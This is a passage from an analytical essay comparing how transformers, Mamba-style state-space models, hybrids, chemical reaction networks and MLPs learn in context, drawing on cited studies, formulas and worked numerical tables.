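The minimal model can't match the current state with earlier ones, so it can't form an induction head. Yet when Gibson and colleagues trained it on a very large number of chains, it did as well as the pair generalizer on both training chains and new ones, as long as its summary φ had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of ten states. The summary can then hold the frequency of every transition, and the decoder reads off the ones that start from the current state.

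They also forced the second attention layer of the full transformer to average over all positions. All four strategies appeared again once the network's vectors had a length of about 100. The same architecture can therefore generalize optimally either by looking up what followed the current state or by tallying every transition and consulting the tally.

These routes differ in ways that matter for some generalizations. In its simplest form, an induction head needs room for about three separate copies of the set of states, or 30 dimensions for ten states. The tally needs 100. With 1,000 states, the figures would be 3,000 and a million, so a finding about how wide an induction network must be would tell us little about a pooling network. The pooling route also has an advantage. A system can keep an average in a store of fixed size by updating it at each step:

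φₙ = φₙ₋₁ + (λₙ − φₙ₋₁)/n

This doesn't require attention, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks or mixtures of chemicals could do it.

Task diversity had the same effect with either circuit available for generalizing. The transformer memorized when it trained on few chains and generalized when it trained on many. Kim's argument gives no reason to expect this agreement, but the result is not a strong counterexample, because the two versions of the network had the same data, optimizer and first layer. The researchers also had to block the induction head to get the tally. When either circuit could form, a network with vectors of length 64 formed an induction head, and nobody has shown a wider network forming the tally without the block.

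### The same pattern in regression

Earlier evidence that in-context learning depends on task diversity comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023). In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained an eight-layer transformer on linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 examples per task. They varied the number of weight vectors *w* in the training data. The ideal memorizing predictor averages those vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples, and the ideal generalizing predictor is ridge regression.

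With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it did better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but had a higher loss on the training tasks. Training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the memorizing predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it.

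Raventós and colleagues called the second regime non-Bayesian because a Bayesian whose prior contained only the training tasks would memorize them. But ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a prior that covers all possible tasks, so the label depends on the choice of prior.

Their threshold depends on the network as well as the data. In a smaller transformer with four layers, it was about 2,900 tasks. Adding layers or lengthening the vectors raised it, and a stronger penalty on large weights during training lowered it. This makes sense if a larger network can store more tasks. It also means that a threshold measured in one system can't be applied to another, although the effect has the same direction in Markov chains and regression.

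### Circuits that share parts

Transience also occurs in other tasks. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each context contained two labelled characters, then a third to classify. One of the labelled characters always belonged to the same class as the third, and every class kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label from the context or recall it from training.

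To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the networks gave the swapped label, as in-context learning would. Later they gave the label they had learned in training, but they still needed it to appear in the context. When it was missing, they did little better than chance. When it was present, even beside the wrong character, they copied it. This strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, is a hybrid of in-context and in-weights learning.

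Both strategies used the same label-copying heads in the second layer, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues showed this by combining layers from different points in training. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the sequence of strategies stayed almost the same. When they held the first layer fixed from a given point on, the network kept the strategy it had then.

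The two strategies also helped each other. In-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own in these networks, because it depended on second-layer heads that were forming at the same time as part of the slower hybrid strategy. The hybrid later replaced it, but in-context learning lasted when the researchers made the character to be classified match the one in the context, which removed the hybrid's advantage.

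This complicates the idea that separate circuits compete during training, since training one strategy can also build parts of the competing one. It also shows that generalization can fade through different changes inside a network. In the character task, the first layer changed and the second stayed the same. In the Markov task, the first layer kept attending to the previous state while the second switched from matching to averaging. Classifying these networks by which layer changed would obscure the loss of generalization they share.

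### Predicting behaviour without looking inside

If similar transitions happen in different circuits, researchers may be able to predict them without knowing the circuits. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* for linear regression, classification, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. The one-layer transformer they used for the urn task formed no induction heads, but generalization still appeared and then faded.

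They treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use. The network's prediction is a mixture of an ideal memorizing predictor *M* and an ideal generalizing predictor *G*:

prediction = p · M + (1 − p) · G

The weight *p* depends on the amount of training *N* through

log(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The formula assumes that neural networks' loss falls as a power of the amount of training, so that later data count for less, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short program, compressed it together with any tables it needs, and measured the file size. They raised this size to a power β before comparing the two predictors. The memorizing program has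 to store every training task, so its penalty grows with the number of tasks.

Suppose α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and C = 10:

| Training steps | Log odds of memorizing | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 99.3% |

Generalization comes first because it is simpler, and memorizing replaces it once the lower loss from memorizing outweighs the complexity penalty. If more training tasks double the penalty to 20, the switch moves from 10,000 steps to 40,000. Memorizing also reduces the loss by less when there are many tasks, which delays the switch further.

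The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, then tested the formula on the rest. Across 72 such sets of experiments, the formula matched the transformers' predictions very closely. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. It also correctly predicted that the time until generalization fades grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although in the two longest cases the transformer memorized more slowly than predicted.

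### Is this a law above the level of circuits?

The formula has no terms for attention heads or layers, and it works for tasks that transformers solve in different ways. Like Shepard's curve, it has a derivation, which supports a general law better than a list of networks that happen to fit it.

But the constants are not general. Wurgaft and colleagues refitted them for different settings, and the complexity penalty shrank as they widened the MLPs. In three classification settings, the formula failed to predict how readily the network memorized a few items, so they multiplied the estimated size of the generalizing program by five. File size can't capture how hard a program is for a transformer to implement, since a short program can be harder than a long one. That difficulty depends partly on the circuits available for the strategy.

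Gibson and colleagues showed the same thing when they slowed down one attention pattern. This doubled the threshold for generalizing, even though the training data and the ideal predictors' losses and program lengths stayed the same. The formula could fit this result only with new constants. We can predict the direction of the change from the circuit, but not from the formula alone.

The two accounts also make different predictions for very diverse training data. According to the formula, the log odds of memorizing keep growing as long as memorizing gives any reduction in loss, so generalization should eventually fade for any fixed number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues use this to dispute the claim of Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, networks that still generalized were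 getting closer to both the generalizing and the memorizing predictor, but faster to the memorizing one. However, they used at most 4,096 tasks and less noise than Raventós and colleagues, so they haven't tested the claim in its original setting. If capacity is limited to about 7,000 chains, as Gibson and colleagues propose, a network trained on more than that should never memorize. A long enough training run with, say, 10,000 chains could distinguish the two accounts.

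The formula also covers only two strategies at a time, so it would have to be extended for the Markov networks, which have four. It applies only after an initial period of training and was tested on sequences from the training tasks. Every network in these experiments was a transformer, so the formula's success can't show that the pattern holds in other architectures.

It does support a law of the kind Fodor described for economics, one that holds across different mechanisms and has exceptions that only the mechanisms explain. We have good reason to expect that a new transformer trained on a mixture of tasks will generalize more if there are more tasks, and will return to memorizing if training goes on long enough and the network has room to store the tasks. To predict how many tasks or training steps these changes would take, we would have to run the experiment or know more about the circuits.

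## State-space models and transformers compared

A transformer keeps its whole context available, while a state-space model has only a state of fixed size. Engineers can train both on the same data, and both learn in context. Comparing them is therefore a good way to test which findings about in-context learning still hold when a model stores its context differently.

### The recurrence and its decay

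At each token, a state-space layer updates its state by a rule of this form:

new state = decay × old state + what the current token writes

In the regression problem, the state can be a vector *w*, and each example can write the product of its answer and its input:

wₜ = a · wₜ₋₁ + yₜxₜ

The prediction for a query *q* is then

wₜ · q = Σₛ aᵗ⁻ˢ yₛ(xₛ · q)

With *a* = 1 there is no decay, and the sum equals linear attention over the examples, which amounts to one step of gradient descent. A layer that keeps a running total can therefore make the same predictions on every prompt as a layer that keeps every example. With *a* below 1, examples lose influence as more tokens arrive. At *a* = 0.9, an example seven steps back counts less than half as much as the latest one.

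Take the examples x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = −1, the query (1, 1), and a decay of 0.9:

| Order of the examples | State after the first | State after the second | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 2, then (0, 1) → −1 | (2, 0) | (1.8, −1) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) → −1, then (1, 0) → 2 | (0, −1) | (2, −0.9) | 1.1 |

Without decay, both orders give w = (2, −1) and a prediction of 1. The order carries no information about the rule, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 comes entirely from the realizer and is what Block calls a realization property.

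However, order effects alone don't show that a network is recurrent. LLaMA-7B, a transformer, also changed its predictions when Shen and colleagues reordered its examples. If the rule drifts over time, any good predictor should discount old examples, so a bias toward recent ones would be a property of its design.

In Mamba, the decay is not a constant. The layer computes a gate *g* between 0 and 1 from each token, and in a simplified form that theorists often use, the rule becomes

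new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × what the current token writes

A gate near 1 replaces the state with the new token's contribution, and a gate near 0 leaves it almost unchanged. Before this step, a short convolution blends each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, so information from neighbouring tokens can mix without going through the state.

### The first comparisons

In 2024 it was still unclear whether models without attention could learn in context as well as transformers. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) found that Mamba closely matched transformers on simple functions and on language tasks. Mamba also seemed to improve its internal representations step by step, as transformers do.

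In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park and colleagues (2024) trained small models of about equal size from scratch, one task at a time. Mamba and the transformer did about equally well on linear regression, but each struggled with a task that the other learned.

Mamba learned sparse parity, while the transformer did no better than guessing. In this task, each input consists of ten numbers, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at two positions, which stay the same throughout the prompt. There are only 45 possible pairs of positions, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so ten examples are nearly always enough to identify the right pair. The transformer failed even though the prompts had 140 examples. It did well at retrieval, where the model reads 32 pairs of random vectors and has to return the partner of a given one, but Mamba had trouble with this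 task.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the size of the network, but no model with a fixed-size state can. A state of *b* bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so it can't distinguish all the binary strings longer than *b*, and a model can't reproduce strings that its state can't distinguish. A failure to learn a task after a fixed amount of training wouldn't prove such a limit. Pretrained transformers were also far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving text.

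### What Mamba learns from regression

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved what a one-layer Mamba learns when it trains on regression prompts with *N* examples. Seen through the trained weights, its state follows the rule

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)(βyₜxₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where β is a constant. Each example moves the state a small part of the way towards βyₜxₜ. For normally distributed inputs, the average of yx is the true weight vector, so the state comes to point in the right direction. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the same rate as for a one-layer transformer, which gives all examples nearly equal weight.

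Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent, but it is quite a loose one. Ordinary online gradient descent moves *w* by a multiple of (y − w · x)x, so it makes no change when *w* already fits the example. Mamba's rule averages the products yx and does not correct errors, so it can change *w* even when the fit is perfect. For example, if w = (2, −1), β = 1 and a = 0.9, and the next example is x = (1, 0) with y = 2, the current *w* fits perfectly, but Mamba's rule changes it to (2, −0.9).

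Jiang and colleagues also assume the decay instead of deriving it. They fix *a* at 2^(−1/N), so the oldest example counts about half as much as the newest, but the proof leaves open whether training would produce this value. Their state also decays once more when the query arrives, which would change the two predictions in the example above to 0.72 and 0.99.

Because that proof keeps the gate constant, it leaves out much of what distinguishes Mamba. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, let the gate learn. They write a one-layer Mamba as linear attention in which example *i* has the extra weight

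gᵢ × (1 − gᵢ₊₁) × (1 − gᵢ₊₂) × …

with one factor for every later token. If the gate is near zero for a corrupted example, the example adds almost nothing to the state and also erases almost nothing from it. They proved that Mamba can learn to do this and then classify correctly even when nearly all the examples in a prompt are corrupted. A transformer with linear attention needs more than half of them to be clean. The guarantee requires enough corrupted examples in training, with corruptions related to those in the test.

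*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) studies tasks in which the answer depends on a single direction of the input through a nonlinear function. Because of its gate, Mamba needs fewer examples than a linear transformer, and about as many as a transformer with nonlinear attention. Classifying models by whether they use attention or recurrence would group the two transformers together and miss that, on these tasks, Mamba is closer to the nonlinear transformer than the linear one is.

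### Where each architecture stores an association

In the prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right continuation is 3. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on such prompts, each with 32 key-value pairs, and traced how the information travels. They replaced the relevant key (here the first C) with a wrong one, which destroyed performance. They then restored the original activations at a single position just before the second layer.

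If restoring the position of the value (the 3) rescues the answer, the first layer must have copied the key there. This is what the previous-token head does in an induction circuit. If restoring the final position rescues the answer, the first layer must already have completed the retrieval. The table gives the probability of the right answer in the widest models:

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final position |
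|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is a recurrent model that uses its prediction error to correct its state. The four architectures divide cleanly into two pairs, which we could not have seen from accuracy alone.

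Mamba's mechanism is more like the transformer's than it first appears. Arora and colleagues found that, in Mamba's first layer, the short convolution joined keys to values and the recurrent state only retrieved them. When the convolution covered fewer than two tokens, Mamba couldn't learn the task at all. In nine of the ten models that learned the task, the convolution carried the key to the token after the value. They count this as induction because the model first attaches the key to a later position and then searches for it.

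Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, had found the same delay in a Mamba with 130 million parameters trained on ordinary text. When "A B" occurred, the convolution combined the two tokens and wrote them into the state at the position after B. Layer 17 of 24 mattered most. Wang and colleagues could not explain the delay, but the two groups used different tasks and training data, so it is unlikely to be a result of one group's set-up.

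The circuit depends on the task as well as the architecture. In a second task from Arora and colleagues, a grammar generated the sequences, and any number of tokens could separate a key from its value. Mamba performed best of the architectures on this task. It still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4% with its convolution removed, and restoring the value's position now recovered most of its performance. Mamba had learned a two-layer induction mechanism like the transformer's.

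The architectures did not independently arrive at joining a key to a later position and then searching for it. Engineers have used associative recall as a test when designing new models, including Based, and they keep the components that pass. The convergence is therefore partly the work of designers, as with Block's pens, and may not show that the task demands both stages. We have less reason to expect these stages in a system that nobody designed for recall.

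### Comparing features across architectures

Wang and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of model represent. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature of Pythia-160M, a transformer, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

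The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. Wang and colleagues provide two baselines for comparison. Matching Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different random start gave 0.76, and matching two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the match by only 0.02 more than changing the random start did. When they compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the architectures.

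This is good evidence of shared features but weak evidence about in-context learning. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a particular token, suffix or punctuation mark. Both models were also trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so the shared features may come from the data. Wang and colleagues compared the structure of the induction circuits by eye, without a numerical measure of similarity.

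A later comparison reports a more dramatic figure. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 99.98% of Mamba's features were "aligned" with a feature of a small Pythia. They measured the overlap between the sets of tokens on which two features are active:

overlap = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which at least one is active

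A pair counted as aligned if its overlap was above 0.35, but the highest overlap for any pair was only 0.41. If two features with that overlap are each active on 100 tokens, they share about 58 of them. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the data, and they did not measure how much overlap unrelated features would have. With 32,768 Pythia features as possible matches, even an unrelated feature might overlap fairly well with one of them. The 99.98% is therefore not evidence that the two models learned the same concepts.

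### Three jobs within one task

Similar features and circuits do not explain why the architectures perform equally well on one task and so differently on another. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, divide in-context regression into three subtasks and examine what each architecture needs to perform each one.

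Imagine predicting how patients respond to a drug when the results come back late. Evidence assembly means matching each result with the record of the patient it belongs to. Belief maintenance means combining the matched pairs into an estimate of how the drug works. Addressing means finding the record of the patient whose result is due next. The best possible prediction uses all three:

prediction = (record addressed) · (estimate)

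estimate = Σ weight × record × result

They measure performance by cumulative regret, the total extra loss compared with the ideal Bayesian predictor:

regret after T steps = Σₜ (loss of the system at step t − loss of the Bayesian at step t)

If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the average gap per step stays roughly constant, whereas if it grows with √*T*, the average gap shrinks towards zero. Unlike the loss on a final query, regret also includes mistakes made while the context is still short.

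**Belief maintenance.** In ordinary regression prompts, each answer comes with its own input, so the only difficulty is making the estimate. A single layer of linear attention or of a fixed-decay state-space model can weight an example only by how long ago it appeared. Arda and colleagues proved that any system limited this way has regret of at least a constant times √T. The state-space model reaches that minimum. Attention, which weights all examples in its window equally, has regret at least 2/√3 times as large, or about 15% more.

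Fading helps even when the rule never changes, because one fixed set of weights has to serve both short and long contexts. A window of 200 examples, each with weight 1/200, averages out noise in the long run about as well as a decay of 0.99, where the newest example has weight 0.01. But after 100 examples the window has only 50% of its total weight in use, while the decaying system has 63%, so its early predictions are shrunk less toward zero. Summed over all steps, the squared share of weight not yet in use is about 67 for the window and 50 for the decay.

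Ordinary transformers can escape this restriction because they have softmax and more layers, and so can full state-space models. But they still tend towards the same preferences in training. In single-layer versions of practical models, a transformer learned flatter weights and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, learned decaying ones, regardless of which the task called for. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret when flat weights were best, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's when decaying weights were best. Starting each model from weights that favoured the other pattern largely closed both gaps. Mamba therefore learns the recency bias in the worked example easily, but it can also learn to do without it.

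When each answer arrives *K* steps after its input, a state-space model can span the delay with a convolution that covers *K* + 1 tokens, which leaves its state free for the estimate. Attention needs two layers, and its window has to both span the delay and support the estimate. To keep regret to the order of √T, that window must grow with √T, so the state-space model needs less memory when delays are short.

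Experiments supported this. With a delay of 16 steps, two-layer models of both kinds improved only when their first layer could reach 17 tokens. The smallest transformer that did well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did well.

**Addressing.** Suppose that each input comes with a key, and the system has to find the latest input with a matching key. The system can't rely on position, because the keys come in a new random order each time. Softmax attention has an exponential advantage in width on this task. To choose among *R* keys, it needs vectors whose dimension grows only with log *R*, while the state-space models covered by the proof need a state that grows almost in proportion to *R*.

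Softmax makes this possible because it can amplify small differences between scores. Suppose there are 1,024 keys, and the overlap between any two is less than a third of a key's overlap with itself. If the matching key has a score of 15, every other score is below 5. The match then gets at least 1 / (1 + 1,023 · e⁻¹⁰) of the attention, or about 96%. With linear attention, the match has a weight of 15 and each of the other 1,023 keys may have a weight of almost 5, so together they can outweigh it. Arda and colleagues proved that linear attention with a fixed depth fails at this task at any width.

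A state-space model can succeed by storing the candidates separately in its state. One construction uses two numbers per key in each head, so 1,024 keys take 2,048 numbers per head. Doubling the number of keys doubles that count, but adds only a fixed amount to the length that attention needs.

The lower bound applies to models whose gates depend on the input only in the first layer. Mamba has such gates in every layer, so the evidence for Mamba is experimental. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the smallest width at which a two-layer transformer did well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. A transformer without softmax did badly, as the theory predicts.

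Arda and colleagues therefore explain both the similarities and the differences. A comparison of architectures on "in-context learning" in general will favour whichever one is better at the hardest part of the chosen task.

### Why retrieval breaks in Mamba

The limits on state size suggest that Mamba fails at retrieval because its state can't hold enough of the text. If so, it should do well when the question comes before the text, since it then has only one item to remember. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested this with prompts that name a person, list many names with ten-digit numbers, and then ask for that person's number. Two Mamba-2 models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters got steadily worse as the list grew.

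Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" before the correct entry. This more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The state was still the same size, so limited state size can't have been the whole problem.

They traced the failure to the gates. When they copied the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level seen with the marker. Copying the values in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level seen without the marker. Increasing the gates for those ten digits alone made retrieval nearly perfect.

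The gates were wrong because the information they needed arrived too late. Each gate depends only on the current token's vector in that layer, and this vector takes several layers to reflect that the entry is the one the prompt asked for. With the marker, a simple probe could detect this within one or two layers. Without the marker, the signal took nearly ten layers to develop fully, and the gates lagged several layers behind the vectors. By then, the token had already passed through some of the layers that matter most for storing the number.

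The phonebooks are artificial and the study covers only Mamba-2, but the intervention on the gates is strong evidence that the delay found by Yarden and colleagues depends on how Mamba computes its gates. A limit due to state size would apply to every system with a small state, whereas a recurrent network with a different gate might not have this delay, even with a state of the same size.

### Hybrid models

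If attention is good at addressing and recurrence is good at keeping a running estimate, a network with both should do well at tasks that neither can do alone. Park and colleagues built such a network, MambaFormer, by replacing a transformer's MLPs with Mamba blocks and adding another Mamba block at the start. It needs no positional encoding because the recurrence already processes tokens in order. MambaFormer learned both sparse parity and vector retrieval, and it did about as well as the better of the transformer and Mamba on every task they tried.

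Developers of larger language models have combined the two kinds of layer for the same reason, using attention to retrieve particular tokens. Yarden and colleagues think this works well to get around the limits of a small state. They add that the state-space layers in a hybrid still have to select what to store, so the problem with the gates remains relevant.

MambaFormer's success shows that attention and Mamba can work together in one network. The design suggests that attention handles retrieval and Mamba handles parity, but to confirm this, researchers would have to disable each component in a trained hybrid and see on which task performance drops.

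Hybrid models also make it awkward to treat transformers and state-space models as two separate groups of in-context learners. A hybrid has both attention and state-space layers, so a finding about either architecture might hold in some of its layers and not in others.

### One function at different costs, or two abilities

One could read these results as showing a single ability that requires more resources in some architectures than in others. Linear attention and a recurrence without decay compute the same function. Trained Mamba and trained transformers learn regression at the same rate, and both can attach a key to a value and search for it. Mamba can address more items if it has a larger state. On this reading, the architectures have the same ability but different amounts of memory.

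The other reading is that keeping an estimate and looking up stored items are different abilities, and the architectures seem alike only on tasks where an estimate is enough. In regression, a fixed-size summary of the examples is enough. With 20-dimensional inputs, the exact ridge solution depends on the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, which together contain 230 distinct numbers however many examples there are. Random key-value pairs have no such summary, so a system that must be able to return any of them needs storage that grows with their number.

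The second reading is better supported, because the two abilities meet Craver's condition for splitting a kind. A model can use more examples to improve an estimate without needing more storage, but the number of items to look up can eventually exceed the capacity of any fixed-size state. Jelassi and colleagues proved that no fixed-size state is large enough to copy strings of unlimited length.

Transformers and state-space models can both keep an estimate and look things up, while linear attention, which belongs to the transformer family, fails at addressing. The split therefore does not fall between the two architectures. A finding about how predictions improve with more regression examples has a good chance of carrying over from one architecture to the other. A finding about how many items a model can retrieve is much less likely to carry over, even between two transformers if one lacks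 softmax.

### Whether associative memory unifies them

Behrouz and colleagues view all architectures as associative memories, a view that covers both abilities. On this view, a system finds its mapping *M* from keys to values by minimizing some measure of error over the pairs it has seen. Architectures differ in which measure they use and how they minimize it.

For a recurrence without decay, the loss is −(Mk) · v, which is low when Mk, the memory's output for key k, points in the direction of the correct value v. One gradient step on this loss adds vkᵀ to the memory M, which is the update in linear attention. Decay corresponds to a penalty on large weights. DeltaNet instead uses the squared error |Mk − v|² as its loss, which leads to the delta rule. For regression, the delta rule with learning rate *r* is ordinary online gradient descent.

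Softmax attention computes the output *m* that minimizes Σᵢ s(kᵢ, q)|vᵢ − m|², where s(kᵢ, q) measures how well the key kᵢ matches the query q. This output is the average of the values vᵢ, weighted by s(kᵢ, q).

These derivations are correct, but systems that fit the description can behave very differently. Here are four of them on prompts from the regression example:

| Examples and query | Linear attention | Decay of 0.9 | Delta rule, r = 1 | Softmax attention |
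|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 2, then (0, 1) → −1; query (1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same examples in reverse; query (1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) → 2, three times; query (1, 0) | 6 | 5.42 | 2 | 2 |

To predict whether an associative memory will be sensitive to order or what it will do with a repeated example, we need to know its particular measure and method. When an example is repeated, the delta rule stops changing the memory once the prediction is correct, while linear attention keeps adding to it. The framework is useful for comparing and designing architectures because it makes these choices explicit.

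It is less convincing as a claim about what in-context learners have in common. The measure for linear attention has no minimum, since a larger *M* can always lower it. Behrouz and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving far from the previous state, and with this penalty the minimum is the update that the architecture already makes. The measure fits the update because they chose it to fit, much as Dherin and colleagues constructed losses for arbitrary weight changes.

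Softmax attention differs because its solution depends on the query, so the system has to solve the problem anew for each query from a complete list of keys and values. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge the difference by calling this "non-parametric" in-context learning and the recurrent kind "parametric". But the distinction that matters for copying and addressing is whether the system keeps a list or a summary, and the shared name "in-context learning" obscures it.

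The framework's categories also don't match what Arora and colleagues found inside trained models. The framework groups Based with other forms of linear attention because of its update rule, and puts softmax attention in a separate category. But Based and softmax attention both carried the key to the value's position and retrieved the value in a later layer, whereas DeltaNet and Mamba completed the retrieval in one layer. The short convolution contributed heavily to this, and it is not part of the measure of error or the method of minimizing it.

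## Generalizations tested on very different systems

Engineers designed both transformers and state-space models to predict text, so a finding that holds in both may come from this shared background. Researchers have also found in-context learning in people, simulated chemicals, plain feedforward networks and models of DNA. A generalization that also holds in these systems is much less likely to depend on a common design.

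### How a mixture of chemicals finds a match

The reaction networks of Floyd and colleagues are the furthest from a language model. The input is one long vector *z*, made up of the context items followed by a query that is an exact copy of one of them. The network has to indicate which one. In the simplest version, each reaction turns one chemical species into another at a rate that depends on the whole input:

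kᵣ = exp(Kᵣ · z)

Training sets the vectors Kᵣ. The reactions run until the concentrations stop changing, and a linear read-out turns the concentrations into a prediction. With two species, A and B, the final share of A is

exp(K₁ · z) / (exp(K₁ · z) + exp(K₂ · z))

This looks like the softmax in attention, but the terms that compete are chemical species, not context items. The network uses what Floyd and colleagues call subspace projection, and no part of it compares the query with one item at a time. All inputs whose query equals the first item form one subspace, and all inputs whose query equals the second item form another. Training has to place the vectors so that the concentrations differ reliably between the two subspaces.

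Two species can't do this, even with two context items that are single numbers. The natural choice is K₁ = (1, −2, 1) and K₂ = (−2, 1, 1), where the last component multiplies the query:

| Input (item 1, item 2, query) | Query matches | K₁ · z | K₂ · z | Dominant species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3) | item 1 | 4 | −2 | A |
| (1, 3, 3) | item 2 | −2 | 4 | B |
| (1, 3, 1) | item 1 | −4 | 2 | B |
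| (3, 1, 1) | item 2 | 2 | −4 | A |

If A stands for item 1 and B for item 2, the network is right only when the query matches the larger number. In the simulations, accuracy levelled off at about 50%. Two species were enough only when training was limited to cases where the query matched the larger number.

Counting parameters gives the same result. Each subspace has two branches, one where the matching item is larger and one where it is smaller, and each branch needs its own vector. For *N* context items of dimension *D* and *S* species,

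numbers needed = 2N(N + 1)D

numbers available = S(S − 1)(N + 1)D

With N = 2 and D = 1, the network needs 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 12 numbers. Two species have two reactions, one in each direction, which supply only 2 × 3 = 6. Three species have six reactions, which supply 6 × 3 = 18, and networks with three species learned the task.

Floyd and colleagues also removed connections at random from larger networks. The count predicted the best accuracy over many training runs surprisingly well, but it doesn't apply to every kind of chemistry. In a winner-take-all network, where species compete for a shared resource, one answer can serve as the default whenever no vector has a large product with the input. Such networks can work with fewer numbers than the formula requires, so the 12 applies to one way of doing the task, not to every way.

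### Whether matching is enough

These networks meet the definition of in-context learning, but they apply the same rule, "find the identical item", to every input. They learned that rule in training and don't infer it from examples in the input. The input doesn't include labels. The network gives the position of the matching item, and someone would then have to look up that item's label.

*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for in-context learning, requiring a system to work out a hidden function from examples and apply it to a new input, which excludes copying. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) is more lenient, treating matching as in-context classification with one example per class.

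A system can also succeed at matching without having learned to find the most similar item. Tong and Pehlevan trained networks to pick which of five points, evenly spaced around a circle, was closest to a sixth. When the five points came in clockwise order during training, none of the networks could handle scrambled points. With ordered points, the first of them and the sixth point determine the answer, so a network doesn't have to compare the sixth point with all five. Similarly, a trained three-species chemical network failed on numbers outside its training range, while one that Floyd and colleagues built by hand worked for numbers of any size.

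Excluding matching from in-context learning altogether would be odd, since an induction head does little more than match and copy. But the behaviour of a system that only matches is much better evidence about other systems that retrieve items from their context than about systems that infer rules.

### Diverse training data

Transformers tend to memorize when they train on few tasks and to learn in context when they train on many. Tong and Pehlevan tested whether this holds without attention. They used standalone MLPs, which receive all the examples and the query as one long vector, and MLP-Mixers, which alternate between processing each position and mixing information across positions.

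In regression, they drew the weight vector for each prompt from a fixed pool. With a small pool, the MLPs, Mixers and transformers all made nearly the same predictions as the ideal memorizing predictor. With a large pool, all three switched to ridge regression. The transformer switched at a somewhat smaller pool size than the other two.

The same happened in classification. Each point belonged to one of *k* clusters, and every cluster kept its label throughout training, so a network could either memorize the labels or read them from the context. Tests on clusters missing from the context, new clusters, and old clusters with swapped labels showed which it did. As *k* grew, all three architectures moved from memorizing to using the context, and the plain MLP needed the most clusters to make this shift.

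The results from the chemical networks support a more qualified version of the law. These networks also memorized when trained on a few tight classes. But with only 250 training sequences, adding classes didn't help them with new classes and made them worse at new items from the old ones. Larger training sets did help. Diversity favours in-context learning only if the system has enough data to find the rule that the varied cases share.

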